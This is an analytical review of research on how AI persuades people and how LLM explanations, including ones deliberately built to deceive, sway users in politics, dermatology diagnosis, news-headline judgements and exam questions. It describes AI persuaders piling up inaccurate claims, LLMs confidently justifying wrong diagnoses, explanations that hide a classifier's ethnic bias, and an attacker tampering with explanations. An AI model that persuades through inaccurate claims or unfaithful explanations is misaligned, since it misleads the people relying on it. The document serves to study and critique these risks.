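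Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 LLMs. The researchers gave some models personal information, such as the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, or their age and party. These models shifted opinions by only 0.43 percentage points more than models without that information. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 2.3 points more than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that depend more on understanding the other person, appealing to their moral values and "deep canvassing", did worse than the instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

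Conversations were generally more persuasive when the AI made more checkable claims, with each extra claim corresponding to about 0.3 points. But the most persuasive methods also tended to make the claims less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the conditions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation and 30% were inaccurate, which is between six and seven inaccurate claims. Across all conditions, it made an average of 5.6 claims per conversation and 16% were inaccurate, which is about one.

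The false claims were probably a side effect of producing more claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Persuasion also did not increase with the number of false claims after the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

Talking with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it. Social contact may explain some of the difference, but a conversation also has room for more claims and lets the AI answer the person's objections.

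*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Three of its four experiments measured how much a text conversation shifted people's views on UK policies, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
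| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and length | About 10 |
| AI without these limits | About 13 |

The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to a similar speed and length, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation on average, down from about 37. People thought the restricted AI made weaker arguments and taught them less. They also felt less understood by it, though this rating fell only about half as much. But they found it more human-like, so seeming human can't explain why the unrestricted AI was more persuasive.

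The limits changed speed, length and the number of claims together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of claims. A large number of claims may also act as a cue that makes a case look strong, as the long list of reasons in Petty and Cacioppo's cigarette advertisement could. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and their results fit it to some extent, because the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. People were also very poor at noticing falsehoods, as the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with whether people felt that the partner had lied or made things up.

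The experiment also removed some social factors that matter elsewhere. People didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI, and all the human persuaders were strangers. The results therefore show that AI can be very persuasive without a respected name or an existing relationship. They don't rule out that these would help, so a friend or family doctor might be more persuasive than a champion debater.

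In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a professional canvasser. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21p and the canvassers raised it by 7p. People also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. Warmth may have helped, but the AI scored higher on every quality the researchers asked about, so people may have rated it well because it had convinced them.

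Most of the effect on political opinions faded within five to ten months. Among people who answered a later survey, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. The AI's effect kept at least as large a share of its original size as the human persuaders' did. Under the elaboration likelihood model, it should have faded faster than theirs if the AI had persuaded people mainly by overwhelming them with claims they had no time to examine.

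## What education and expertise protect against

Many people expect education to make someone harder to fool with a bad explanation. "Education" can mean at least four things, which studies often merge: many years in school, knowledge of the explanation's subject, knowledge of how AI systems work, and a habit of thinking carefully.

Suppose an AI mistakes a harmless mole for melanoma, a skin cancer, and explains that the mole has an irregular border. A historian with a doctorate may be used to doubting what she reads but not know what a normal border looks like. A dermatologist knows that some harmless moles also have irregular borders. A programmer may know that an LLM could write that sentence about almost any mole. That is a reason to discount the explanation, but it doesn't help the programmer judge whether this mole is cancerous. Someone who enjoys hard problems may study the picture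 longer and, not knowing what else to look for, find the irregularity the AI described.

### Formal schooling

Years of schooling are easy to record but are a poor measure of what a person learned. In the survey by Rice and colleagues, people with postgraduate education read charts modestly better than those who had not finished high school, but Yang and colleagues found that bar charts with truncated axes misled even PhD students. Neither study tested how people judge AI explanations.

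Schooling might help people judge such explanations by giving them practice in judging arguments, or only by making them more likely to know the subject. Comparing professionals with the public can't separate the two, because doctors, for example, have had more practice and also know more medicine. A better test would compare people with equally long educations in different fields, such as doctors and lawyers reading the same medical explanation. In Yang and colleagues' study, which came close to this, PhD students in quantitative fields did only slightly better than those in the humanities.

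### Lay people and a skin-cancer AI

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed recent evidence on subject knowledge. *Nature Medicine* published the study under a different title in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical backgrounds took a short tutorial on the warning signs of melanoma, then decided whether pictures of skin showed a melanoma or an ordinary mole. Each person saw 12 pictures, and the AI was wrong about two of them. Some people saw only the AI's prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map, three similar pictures with the same diagnosis, or a short explanation written by an LLM.

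The LLM explanations were not faithful to how the diagnosis was made. One AI made the diagnosis, and the researchers gave the picture and the diagnosis to a separate LLM, GPT-4V, and told it to explain the diagnosis to a lay person. GPT-4V had no access to how the first AI had reached its answer. When the diagnosis was wrong, GPT-4V still argued for it.

The table shows how each format changed people's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with their answers without AI. These figures appear to come from the half of participants who gave their own answer first, because the other half saw the AI's prediction from the start.

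| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 12 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With an LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The main figures are the same in the journal version. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), which covers that version, gives the same numbers for the LLM explanations and the same loss from wrong predictions without an explanation.

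LLM explanations did the most harm when the AI was wrong but still had the best overall result, because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. Ten gains of 13.4 points and two losses of 21.1 average out to a gain of 7.7 points. The same calculation for predictions without explanations gives 4.7, which matches the reported 4.8 apart from rounding.

The LLM's advantage would shrink with a less accurate AI. If the AI is right on a share *p* of cases, an LLM explanation adds 4.8 points more than the bare prediction when the AI is right and subtracts 6.5 points more when it is wrong. The explanation therefore does better than the bare prediction only if 4.8*p* > 6.5(1 − *p*), which requires the AI to be right more than about 58% of the time. This assumes that each format's effects stay the same as the AI gets worse.

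But an AI that inaccurate would not help people in any format. By the same arithmetic, the AI helps only when its accuracy is above about 61% with LLM explanations, or 63% with bare predictions. So on these figures, the LLM explanation beats the bare prediction whenever the AI is worth using.

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because an AI's accuracy varies across kinds of cases. A system that is right 83% of the time overall could be right less than half the time on unusual-looking moles, and a lay person would not know which moles those are. Counting correct answers also treats every mistake as equally serious, although missing a melanoma is usually much worse than worrying about a harmless mole. Across all formats, the AI raised people's accuracy by about 11 points on harmless moles but only about half a point on melanomas, and the melanoma gain could be due to chance.

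Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, as saying that a wrong model hurts people's performance more than a right one helps it. That difference is not evidence that people accepted wrong advice more readily than right advice, because they began at about 70% accuracy. If they did equally well on the pictures the model got right and the ones it got wrong, right advice could raise their accuracy by at most 30 points, while wrong advice could lower it by 70. LLM explanations would then have produced 44% of the possible gain and 30% of the possible loss.

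The comparison between the LLM explanation and the bare prediction is also less certain than it looks in the table. After statistical adjustment, the LLM's extra gain when the AI was right was 5.1 points (95% confidence interval −2.4 to 12.6), and its extra loss when the AI was wrong was 6.2 points (−1.3 to 13.7). Both intervals include zero, so either effect could be zero. The evidence for the combined effect is stronger, because the difference between people's results with right and wrong advice was about 11 points larger with an LLM explanation than without one (1 to 22). This is reasonable evidence that the LLM's prose made people follow the AI more, but the 58% threshold is only a rough estimate.

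Lay people also had trouble judging the quality of LLM explanations. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, LLM explanations improved accuracy 9 to 12 points more than heat maps or similar pictures did. Zewe reports that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. The preprint's estimates point in that direction but don't establish it.

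In one case, the AI misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and the LLM's explanation cited a mismatch between the mole's two halves. According to Xu and colleagues, the LLM rarely invented features and more often applied a medical criterion to something that was only partly present or hard to see.

The tutorial may have made this more persuasive. It taught people a standard checklist for melanoma, covering asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and change over time, and the researchers told the LLM to follow the same checklist. People therefore knew that asymmetry was a warning sign, but probably not how asymmetrical a harmless mole can be. Everyone was taught the checklist, so the experiment can't show whether this small amount of knowledge protected people or made them easier to mislead.

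### Physicians and medical students

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming a disease from a picture alone, with up to three guesses. Without AI, their first guess was right 11.5% of the time. The AI, which was right in about 79% of cases, raised this by 21.5 percentage points.

The physicians gained most from a prediction without an explanation (25.8 points) and least from LLM explanations (17.7), with heat maps and similar pictures in between. The order was reversed among lay people. The 8.1-point difference between the physicians' highest and lowest gains has a confidence interval from −4.4 to 20.7, and DHInsights reports that the published version also treats it as not statistically significant, so other physicians might not do best without an explanation.

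Given that uncertainty, the result may not conflict with Spitzer and colleagues' finding that radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning. If it does, the difference in explanations could be the reason. Xu and colleagues asked for the shortest possible bullet points in support of another system's diagnosis, while the radiologists read a longer chain of reasoning from the model that made the diagnosis.

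When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by about two points or less in every format. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical knowledge acted as a "cognitive firewall". In Zewe's article, the lead author says that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person may use the same explanation to form an initial opinion.

This account is plausible, but the physicians' accuracy is weak evidence for it. At 11.5%, their accuracy had little room to fall. Most of them would have been wrong before they saw the AI's answer, and a physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice without becoming less accurate. Counting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong answers would have measured overreliance much better. By a similar count, the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study often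 followed wrong advice.

Other evidence also suggests that AI can mislead physicians. Xu and colleagues acknowledge earlier studies in which AI misled medical experts in other fields. They also describe an experiment by Groh and colleagues in which physicians used an AI that was right only 47% of the time, and the gap between their accuracy on light and dark skin widened. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that physicians may accept an AI's mistakes on difficult cases.

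Lay people and physicians had different tasks, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of medical knowledge. The researchers therefore gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called a person "deferential" if the AI was also right on every case that person got right. Physicians were 6.7 percentage points less likely than students to be deferential (confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). Among physicians and students together, people with more knowledge of skin disease were 7.3 percentage points less likely to be deferential than those with less (confidence interval 2.2 to 12.4).

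These differences are modest, and the measure doesn't separate resisting the AI from knowing the answer. The AI was wrong on about two and a half of each person's 12 cases. A physician who ignored the AI completely and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each case would have roughly a 74% chance (0.885^2.5) of getting all of those cases wrong. Most such physicians would therefore count as deferential without ever having followed the AI. More knowledgeable people would get more of those cases right and so look less deferential, even if they copied the AI just as often when they were unsure.

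The definition also affects the finding that deferential lay people were less accurate than other lay people before seeing any advice (65.8% against 72.5%). The researchers conclude that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. They may be right, but the definition alone would produce part of the difference, because anyone who was right at least one of the two times the AI was wrong did not count as deferential, and better judges are more likely to manage that.

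Columbia DBMI claims that physicians' resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience", but the preprint's figures don't show a steady increase. People with 10 to 20 years of experience were about 16 points less likely to be deferential than those with one to three years. For those with more than 20 years, the difference was only 3 points, and the interval was wide enough to include a large difference in either direction.

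The physicians' resistance may also depend on forming an opinion before they see the AI's. When the AI's answer came first, the share of deferential physicians rose by 19 points with LLM explanations. This increase was not statistically significant after adjustment, and showing the answer first did not measurably change physicians' final accuracy.

Explanations had one benefit for physicians that they did not have for lay people. With LLM explanations, physicians who were more confident also tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). Among lay people, LLM explanations weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong. Explanations may therefore help experts judge whether their diagnosis is right, even if they don't help them reach the right one.

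Specialists might get more from explanations than general physicians. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanomas with an AI's predictions alone and with explanations added. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of melanomas they caught and the share of harmless moles they cleared) rose from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations. However, only 34 of the dermatologists did better with explanations, and 20 did worse.

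An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations significantly increased dermatologists' trust in the AI and confidence in their own diagnoses. According to Xu and colleagues, it found no significant difference in accuracy. If the explanations really had no effect on accuracy, they made even specialists more trusting and confident without improving their diagnoses.

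### Irrelevant neuroscience

Subject knowledge should help most against explanations that contain irrelevant information, because only someone who knows the subject can tell which parts matter. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues tested this in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008) by comparing 81 novices, 22 students in an introductory cognitive neuroscience course and 48 experts.

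Everyone read descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by an explanation. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to overestimate how many other people know something you know. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one, that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, was circular and only restated the finding. Some versions of each added that brain scans had linked the effect to frontal-lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge, which sounds informative but doesn't improve the reasoning.

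Novices, students and experts all preferred good explanations to bad ones. But novices and students also found explanations more satisfying when they mentioned the brain, especially when the explanations were bad. The students still preferred the neuroscience versions at the end of the term, despite their course. The experts did not prefer these versions, and they rated good explanations lower when they included irrelevant neuroscience.

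This study provides clearer evidence than the dermatology study that experts can recognise a bad explanation, because it compares the same explanations with and without the irrelevant part. It also suggests that a few months of study may not be enough, though 22 students are too few to be sure. However, the experts differed from the other groups in more than knowledge. They had spent longer in education and may have been irritated to see their own field misused.

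Later research has generally supported the main effect. *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) found that length and neuroscience each independently made explanations more satisfying, so added length doesn't fully explain the appeal of neuroscience. *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2024), a meta-analysis of 60 experiments, found a small but reliable effect that varied a lot between studies. Text had a stronger effect than brain images, which is consistent with Michael and colleagues' failure to replicate the persuasive effect of brain images.

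The meta-analysis also found larger effects on how satisfying an explanation seemed than on how convincing it was or on mock jurors' verdicts. A reader can find an explanation that mentions the brain satisfying without accepting its conclusion. The original experiment measured only satisfaction, so it shows that experts are less impressed by irrelevant neuroscience, but not how much that neuroscience would affect anyone's decisions.

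### Knowledge of AI

Knowing how AI works might help people see through its explanations, even on subjects they know nothing about. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues tested how this knowledge affects people's impressions of AI explanations. They compared 96 students taking computer science and AI courses with 53 people from Mechanical Turk who had no AI background.

Participants imagined they were space explorers trapped under a dome. They watched three robots cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch their food. One robot gave reasons for its actions in plain English. Another only announced them, for example by saying it would move right. The third displayed only numbers describing its current state. All three made the same moves, so any difference in how capable they seemed came from how they communicated.

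Both groups placed what the researchers called "unwarranted" faith in the numbers, but for different reasons. People without an AI background took numbers they could not understand as a sign of intelligence. The AI students thought the numbers would help diagnose the robot's behaviour, even when their meaning was unclear. Their training may have given them a better reason to value numbers in general, since engineers do use them to find faults, but it did not stop them from valuing numbers they couldn't interpret.

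Both groups still preferred the robots that used language, especially the one that gave reasons. They credited these robots with emotional intelligence, although nothing showed that the robots were making the right decisions. These findings are about people's impressions, and the robots never gave advice that people could accept or reject. The people in the AI group were students, so professional developers might have been more sceptical.

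Other experiments provide little evidence that technical knowledge protects people. Everyone in Eiband and colleagues' nutrition-app study had an IT background, yet placebic explanations convinced most of those who read them that they understood the app. In Spillner and colleagues' student-dropout experiment, people with AI experience followed correct advice more often than wrong advice when they read text explanations, but not when they saw bar charts. Both groups were small, so this evidence is weak either way.

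Knowing about AI may help people more with interpreting claims about a system than with judging a particular answer. VentureBeat mentions research in which business analysts mistook an AI's accuracy score for a measure of its overall performance, while data scientists understood it differently. Someone who knows what the score measures can at least ask whether the test cases resembled their own.

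Experience with AI is also easy to confuse with trust in it. Xu and colleagues adjusted their results for "human-AI collaboration experience", but they measured it by asking people whether they trusted the AI, found it reliable, were suspicious of it or expected it to do harm. Lay people with higher scores were more likely to be deferential, which is hardly surprising and is little evidence about the effect of knowing how AI works.

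### Thinking style

Need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, is a motivation rather than a form of knowledge. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that people with more of it will pay more attention to arguments, but this protects them only if they can tell that the arguments are bad. An AI's explanation of a wrong answer usually contains some real evidence for that answer, so a motivated reader who lacks the knowledge to weigh it may find more reasons to agree.

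*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments in which a total of 242 people decided whether to approve loans or accept job applicants with an AI's help. Some people saw which details of the particular application had influenced the AI, while others saw a more general rule or summary of how the AI worked. A six-question survey measured participants' need for cognition.

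When the AI was right, the details of the case multiplied people's odds of making a correct decision by about 1.5, while high stated confidence from the AI multiplied those odds by about 2.8.

When the AI was wrong and reported low confidence, the effect of the details depended on people's need for cognition, meaning how much they enjoy thinking. Seeing the details instead of the general summary reduced the share who copied the AI's wrong answer from about 28% to 11% among people with a low need for cognition, but increased it from 17% to about 24% among those with a high need.

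The evidence for this reversal is weak, because it comes from only 133 decisions and barely reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.041). The loan experiment alone should have supplied about 290 such decisions, since each of its 146 participants saw two cases of this kind. Cau and Spano do not clearly explain why so few remained. The percentages in their text also don't match their table of results, whose figures for the hiring task imply that 62% to 81% of people copied the AI. The text and the table both show the reversal, but at very different levels of overreliance. Every participant in the analysis saw some kind of explanation, so the results can't show whether people with a high need for cognition would have done better without one.

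Cau and Spano had also found in earlier work that a high need for cognition offered little protection. In one experiment, it made no overall difference to people's accuracy. In another, where people could choose whether to view explanations, those with a high need for cognition reported more confidence but relied on wrong advice as much as everyone else.

Tests of cognitive reflection measure something closer to whether people check their thinking than whether they enjoy it. They use questions with a tempting wrong answer. In one question that Xu and colleagues gave to physicians and medical students, Mark and Adam have a combined age of 28, and Mark is 20 years older than Adam. Many people first think that Adam is eight, but he is four.

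Each additional correct answer on this three-question test went with a 4.4-point lower chance of being deferential to the skin-disease AI (confidence interval 2.2 to 6.6). The same flaw in the definition of deference applies here, because people who reflect more might be better at diagnosis. But reflection scores did not predict the accuracy of the physicians' first guesses, which makes that explanation less likely. A habit of questioning one's first answer may therefore help people question an AI's answer too, at least when they have medical training.

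In *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (2015), a series of four experiments with 385 college students, Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues found that more analytical students were as impressed by irrelevant neuroscience as the others. To reject it, they would have had to know that brain activity accompanies every mental process, so saying where that activity occurs does not explain why people make a particular mistake.

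## Experiments with explanations built to mislead

An explanation can mislead people by accident, as when an LLM defends another system's wrong diagnosis, but some researchers have built explanations to mislead on purpose. A group at the MIT Media Lab did this in a study of 128 people and a supposed fact-checker. Such experiments can show how much harm a bad explanation does, but their results are easy to overstate because a wrong answer can convince people without any explanation. To measure what the explanation added, researchers need to show some participants the wrong answer alone.

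### Hiding what a classifier relies on

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, describe their work as the first to show experimentally that misleading explanations can manipulate people's trust in a "black box", a model whose workings users cannot inspect. Hospitals and courts increasingly use such models. Developers often explain a black box with a simpler model, such as a short list of rules, that imitates its outputs. They judge the explanation partly by its fidelity, the share of cases in which the two models give the same answer. Lakkaraju and Bastani argue that an explanation can have high fidelity and still hide the black box's biases.

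Suppose, for example, that a system that advises judges on bail recommends jail for defendants from one ethnic group. Most of them live in two districts, so a rule that mentions only the districts matches the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. The rule has a fidelity of 95%, but it leaves out the system's reliance on ethnicity, which would make a judge reject the system.

Lakkaraju and Bastani's user study found that misleading explanations could lead domain experts to trust a problematic model. Expertise may offer little protection because the hidden fact is about the system rather than the subject. A judge knows that ethnicity should not affect bail, but can apply that knowledge only if the explanation reveals that the system uses ethnicity. Under Jacovi and colleagues' causal test, the judge's trust would be unwarranted, since the same list of rules could accompany a system that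 actually used only the districts.

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) points out that these explanations followed fixed templates listing the features behind a decision. An LLM can also argue that the answer is correct, and the two later experiments tested such arguments.

### Wrong verdicts on news headlines

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 Americans each rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After rating each headline, they saw an AI's verdict and could change their rating. About half saw only a label, such as "This is false", while the others also read a reason for it. Everyone received a mixture of right and wrong verdicts.

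As in the smaller study, GPT-3 wrote the explanations, and the "deceptive" ones were those that argued for the wrong verdict, regardless of intent. Danry and colleagues selected explanations that stayed close to the headline and repeated few words, then checked the facts and logic by hand. The final set had one honest and one deceptive explanation for each of 28 headlines. The two kinds did not differ measurably in length, sentiment or reading level. The selection probably made both kinds more convincing than GPT-3's typical output, though newer models may well write better ones.

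The table shows people's average ratings after they saw the verdict, calculated from the published regression.

| Headline | Right label | Right label and explanation | Wrong label | Wrong label and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| False | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| Difference | 1.94 | 2.16 | 0.22 | −0.28 |

Most of the effect came from the wrong label, which raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01 compared with the right label. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.25 points each, enough that people rated false headlines as slightly more believable than true ones.

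The paper gives larger figures for what the explanations added, 0.32 points on false headlines and 0.72 on true ones. These are interaction terms in the regression, not direct measures of the extra change in belief. The 0.72, for example, is the sum of two changes in the last row of the table. Explanations widened the difference between true and false headlines by 0.22 when the verdict was right and reduced it by 0.50 when the verdict was wrong.

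Given those two changes, explanations improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, on average, only if 0.22*p* > 0.50(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of headlines the AI gets right. The AI must therefore be right more than about 69% of the time. This calculation assumes that explanations have the same effects however often the AI is wrong, and the estimates behind it are imprecise.

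### Whether deception persuades better than honesty

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, measured by how far people moved their ratings after reading. On true headlines, people changed their ratings by 0.94 points after a deceptive explanation and 0.54 after an honest one. On false headlines, the figures were 0.68 and 0.39. The researchers had not planned this comparison. They suggest that deceptive explanations may persuade for the same reasons that false news spreads, such as novelty and emotional content.

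Deceptive explanations may simply have had more room to change people's ratings. The final ratings and the amounts by which they changed imply that people began at about 3.3 for true headlines and 2.0 for false ones, so they already leaned towards the correct answer. An honest explanation of a false headline could lower the average rating by only one point before it reached the bottom of the scale, while a deceptive one could raise it by three.

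Deceptive explanations shifted beliefs more than honest ones on true headlines (41% against 31% of the maximum possible shift) but less on false ones (23% against 40%). The paper does not report whether wrong labels without explanations also moved people further than right ones. If they did, the cause would be people's starting beliefs rather than the quality of the deceptive arguments.

Explanations also had no reliable extra effect in a second part of the experiment, in which 610 people judged trivia statements instead of headlines. These results are in the paper's appendix and get little discussion in the main text. Wrong labels alone had a larger effect than they did on headlines, raising belief in false statements by 1.19 points and lowering belief in true ones by 1.38. Adding deceptive explanations did not raise belief in false statements any further. It lowered belief in true ones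 by another 0.18 points, but explanations had no reliable effect on trivia judgments in the regression.

People may have had so little idea of the answers to the trivia questions that the label alone was enough to persuade them. With news, they could compare the headline with what they knew about politics or the world, which gave them more grounds to doubt an argument. This would explain the difference, but nobody has tested it.

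*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), a preprint of the same work, reports a sample of 1,192 people, probably because it includes the trivia group. The published paper's figure of 589 covers only those who judged headlines.

### Logic, reflection and knowledge

The researchers classified an explanation as logically valid if the AI's verdict would have to be right whenever the explanation was true. Suppose a false headline says that a city has banned bicycles from its centre. "The council voted on Monday to ban all bicycles from the centre" is a valid argument for the headline, even though the vote never happened. "Many cyclists have had accidents in the centre" is invalid, because it could be true even if the city had not banned bicycles.

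People believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was invalid (an average rating of about 2.35) than when it was valid (2.58). The wrong label alone produced a rating of 2.39, so an invalid explanation seems to have added nothing to it. This fits the weak evidence for placebic explanations. On true headlines, validity made almost no difference (2.46 against 2.48).

This result is less secure than the main one. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the analysis compares different headlines, some of which may have been harder to believe for other reasons. Judging by the number of ratings, only about 11 of the 28 headlines were false. The published table also lists all 11,780 ratings, including those from people who saw no explanation, although the text says the analysis excluded those ratings.

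Danry and colleagues take the result as a reason to teach people logic. That might help against the argument about cyclists' accidents, but the argument based on the invented council vote has no logical flaw. To reject it, a reader has to know or find out that the vote did not take place.

A habit of reflection did not reliably protect people either. Participants took a three-question cognitive reflection test. After reading a deceptive explanation, those who scored one standard deviation above average rated false headlines only 0.05 points lower than average scorers did, and the difference on true headlines was 0.01. The test is a crude measure of reflection, so a modest benefit remains possible. Xu and colleagues did find some protection among physicians and medical students, but their measure of deference was flawed.

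The paper suggests that people who consider themselves knowledgeable about a false headline may be more likely to believe it when it comes with a deceptive explanation, but the regression supports a weaker claim. With a bare wrong label, people one standard deviation above average in self-rated knowledge rated false headlines 0.16 points lower than average. With a deceptive explanation, they rated them 0.05 points lower. Deceptive explanations therefore seem to have removed most of the advantage of feeling knowledgeable without turning it into a disadvantage.

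Self-rated knowledge is also a poor measure of real knowledge in this experiment, because people rated theirs after seeing the AI's feedback. Reading a confident paragraph about a topic might have made them feel better informed. The same problem affects the finding that wrong labels had more influence on people who trusted AI more. The researchers measured trust at the end, when people who had gone along with the AI had a reason to call it trustworthy.

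### The trust miscalibration gap

Fan and colleagues treat misleading explanations as a security problem. They imagine an attacker who cannot change an AI's answer but can change how the AI explains it, for example by tampering with the software that displays the text. When the answer is wrong, the attacker wants people to keep trusting it. The researchers measure success by what they call the trust miscalibration gap:

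Δ*T*(*q*, *s*) = Eᵤ[*T*(*u*, *q*, *a*)] − Eᵤ[*T*(*u*, *q*, *b*)]

Here *T* is the trust, from 1 to 7, that user *u* reports on question *q*. Explanation *a* defends a wrong answer using framing *s*, a style of presentation. Explanation *b* defends the right answer without special framing. Eᵤ is the average over users. If average trust is 4.2 for the wrong answer's explanation and 5.0 for the right answer's, the gap is −0.8.

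The name can be confusing because a gap of zero is already a bad result, where people trust wrong answers as much as right ones. Users who could tell them apart perfectly would produce a large negative gap (the minimum is −6).

To measure the gap, the researchers recruited 205 people from a US university and Mechanical Turk. Each person saw 40 multiple-choice exam questions from a collection that developers use to test LLMs. The AI's answer was wrong on 30 and right on 10. The LLM Llama 3.3 wrote an explanation for every answer, and the researchers removed the least convincing ones. Participants rated their trust and gave the main reason for it, such as the explanation, their confidence in the answer or their attitude to AI.

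### "Nearly identical" trust

According to the paper's abstract, people reported "nearly identical trust" in explanations of right and wrong answers. This is based on scores of 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones, which cover only the roughly 65% of ratings that people said they had based on the explanation. Across all ratings, the gap is wider, at 4.75 for right answers and 4.38 for wrong ones in the paper's regression. Averages calculated from its table of subjects are slightly higher, at 4.81 and 4.43, but the gap is almost the same.

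The choice of ratings matters because people gave their reasons after seeing the answer. Those who knew the answer would often say they had relied on their own knowledge, and people who said this trusted right answers much more than wrong ones (5.76 against 4.47). The explanation-based ratings would then come mostly from people who could not check the answer, which would explain why they rated right and wrong answers alike.

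The full difference of 0.37 points is still small, at about a fifth of the standard deviation of individual ratings of wrong answers (about 1.9). People did notice something wrong with the wrong answers, but not much. The abstract's statement that misleading explanations preserved "the vast majority" of trust is a weak claim on a scale that starts at 1, because a neutral rating of 4 would count as preserving 84% of the trust people placed in right answers.

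A more serious problem is that nobody saw a wrong answer without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations made people trust wrong answers or whether people would have trusted them anyway. This is a real concern because in the trivia results from Danry and colleagues, a label without an explanation accounted for nearly all of the effect. Trivia statements resemble exam questions more than headlines do.

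The survey asked people how much they trusted the explanation but did not ask them to choose an answer. The results therefore concern trust, not reliance, although the paper describes reliance as the attacker's target. A student might find an explanation fairly trustworthy and still pick another option in an exam.

### Hard questions and tempting answers

The average difference was 0.37 points, but the difference varied by much more than that between kinds of question. The researchers had another LLM, GPT-4o, rate each question's difficulty.

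| Difficulty | Trust when the answer was wrong | Trust when it was right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 | −0.09 |
| High | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |

On easy questions, people could often tell that something was wrong. On hard ones, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones (95% confidence interval for the gap, 0.05 to 0.35). Fan and colleagues suggest that people lose confidence in their own judgement as questions get harder and so defer to the explanation.

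Deference alone would only reduce the gap to zero, because people who defer to any explanation should trust right and wrong answers equally. Something else must have made the wrong answers look better, possibly the questions themselves. An exam question is often hard because one of its wrong options is tempting, and the right answer may look odd to someone who has not studied the subject. If so, people might have preferred the wrong answers even without explanations.

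The results also varied by subject.

| Subject | Trust when the answer was wrong | Trust when it was right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 | −0.08 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |

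The researchers conclude that people are most vulnerable in "fact-driven" subjects, where an explanation can sound authoritative, and less vulnerable where they can follow the reasoning. Mathematics fits this account, but history does not fit it well, since it depends heavily on facts and yet has the largest negative gap. People may have known more about politics and history than about physiology or management. The subjects may also have differed in difficulty, which the figures for each subject do not adjust for.

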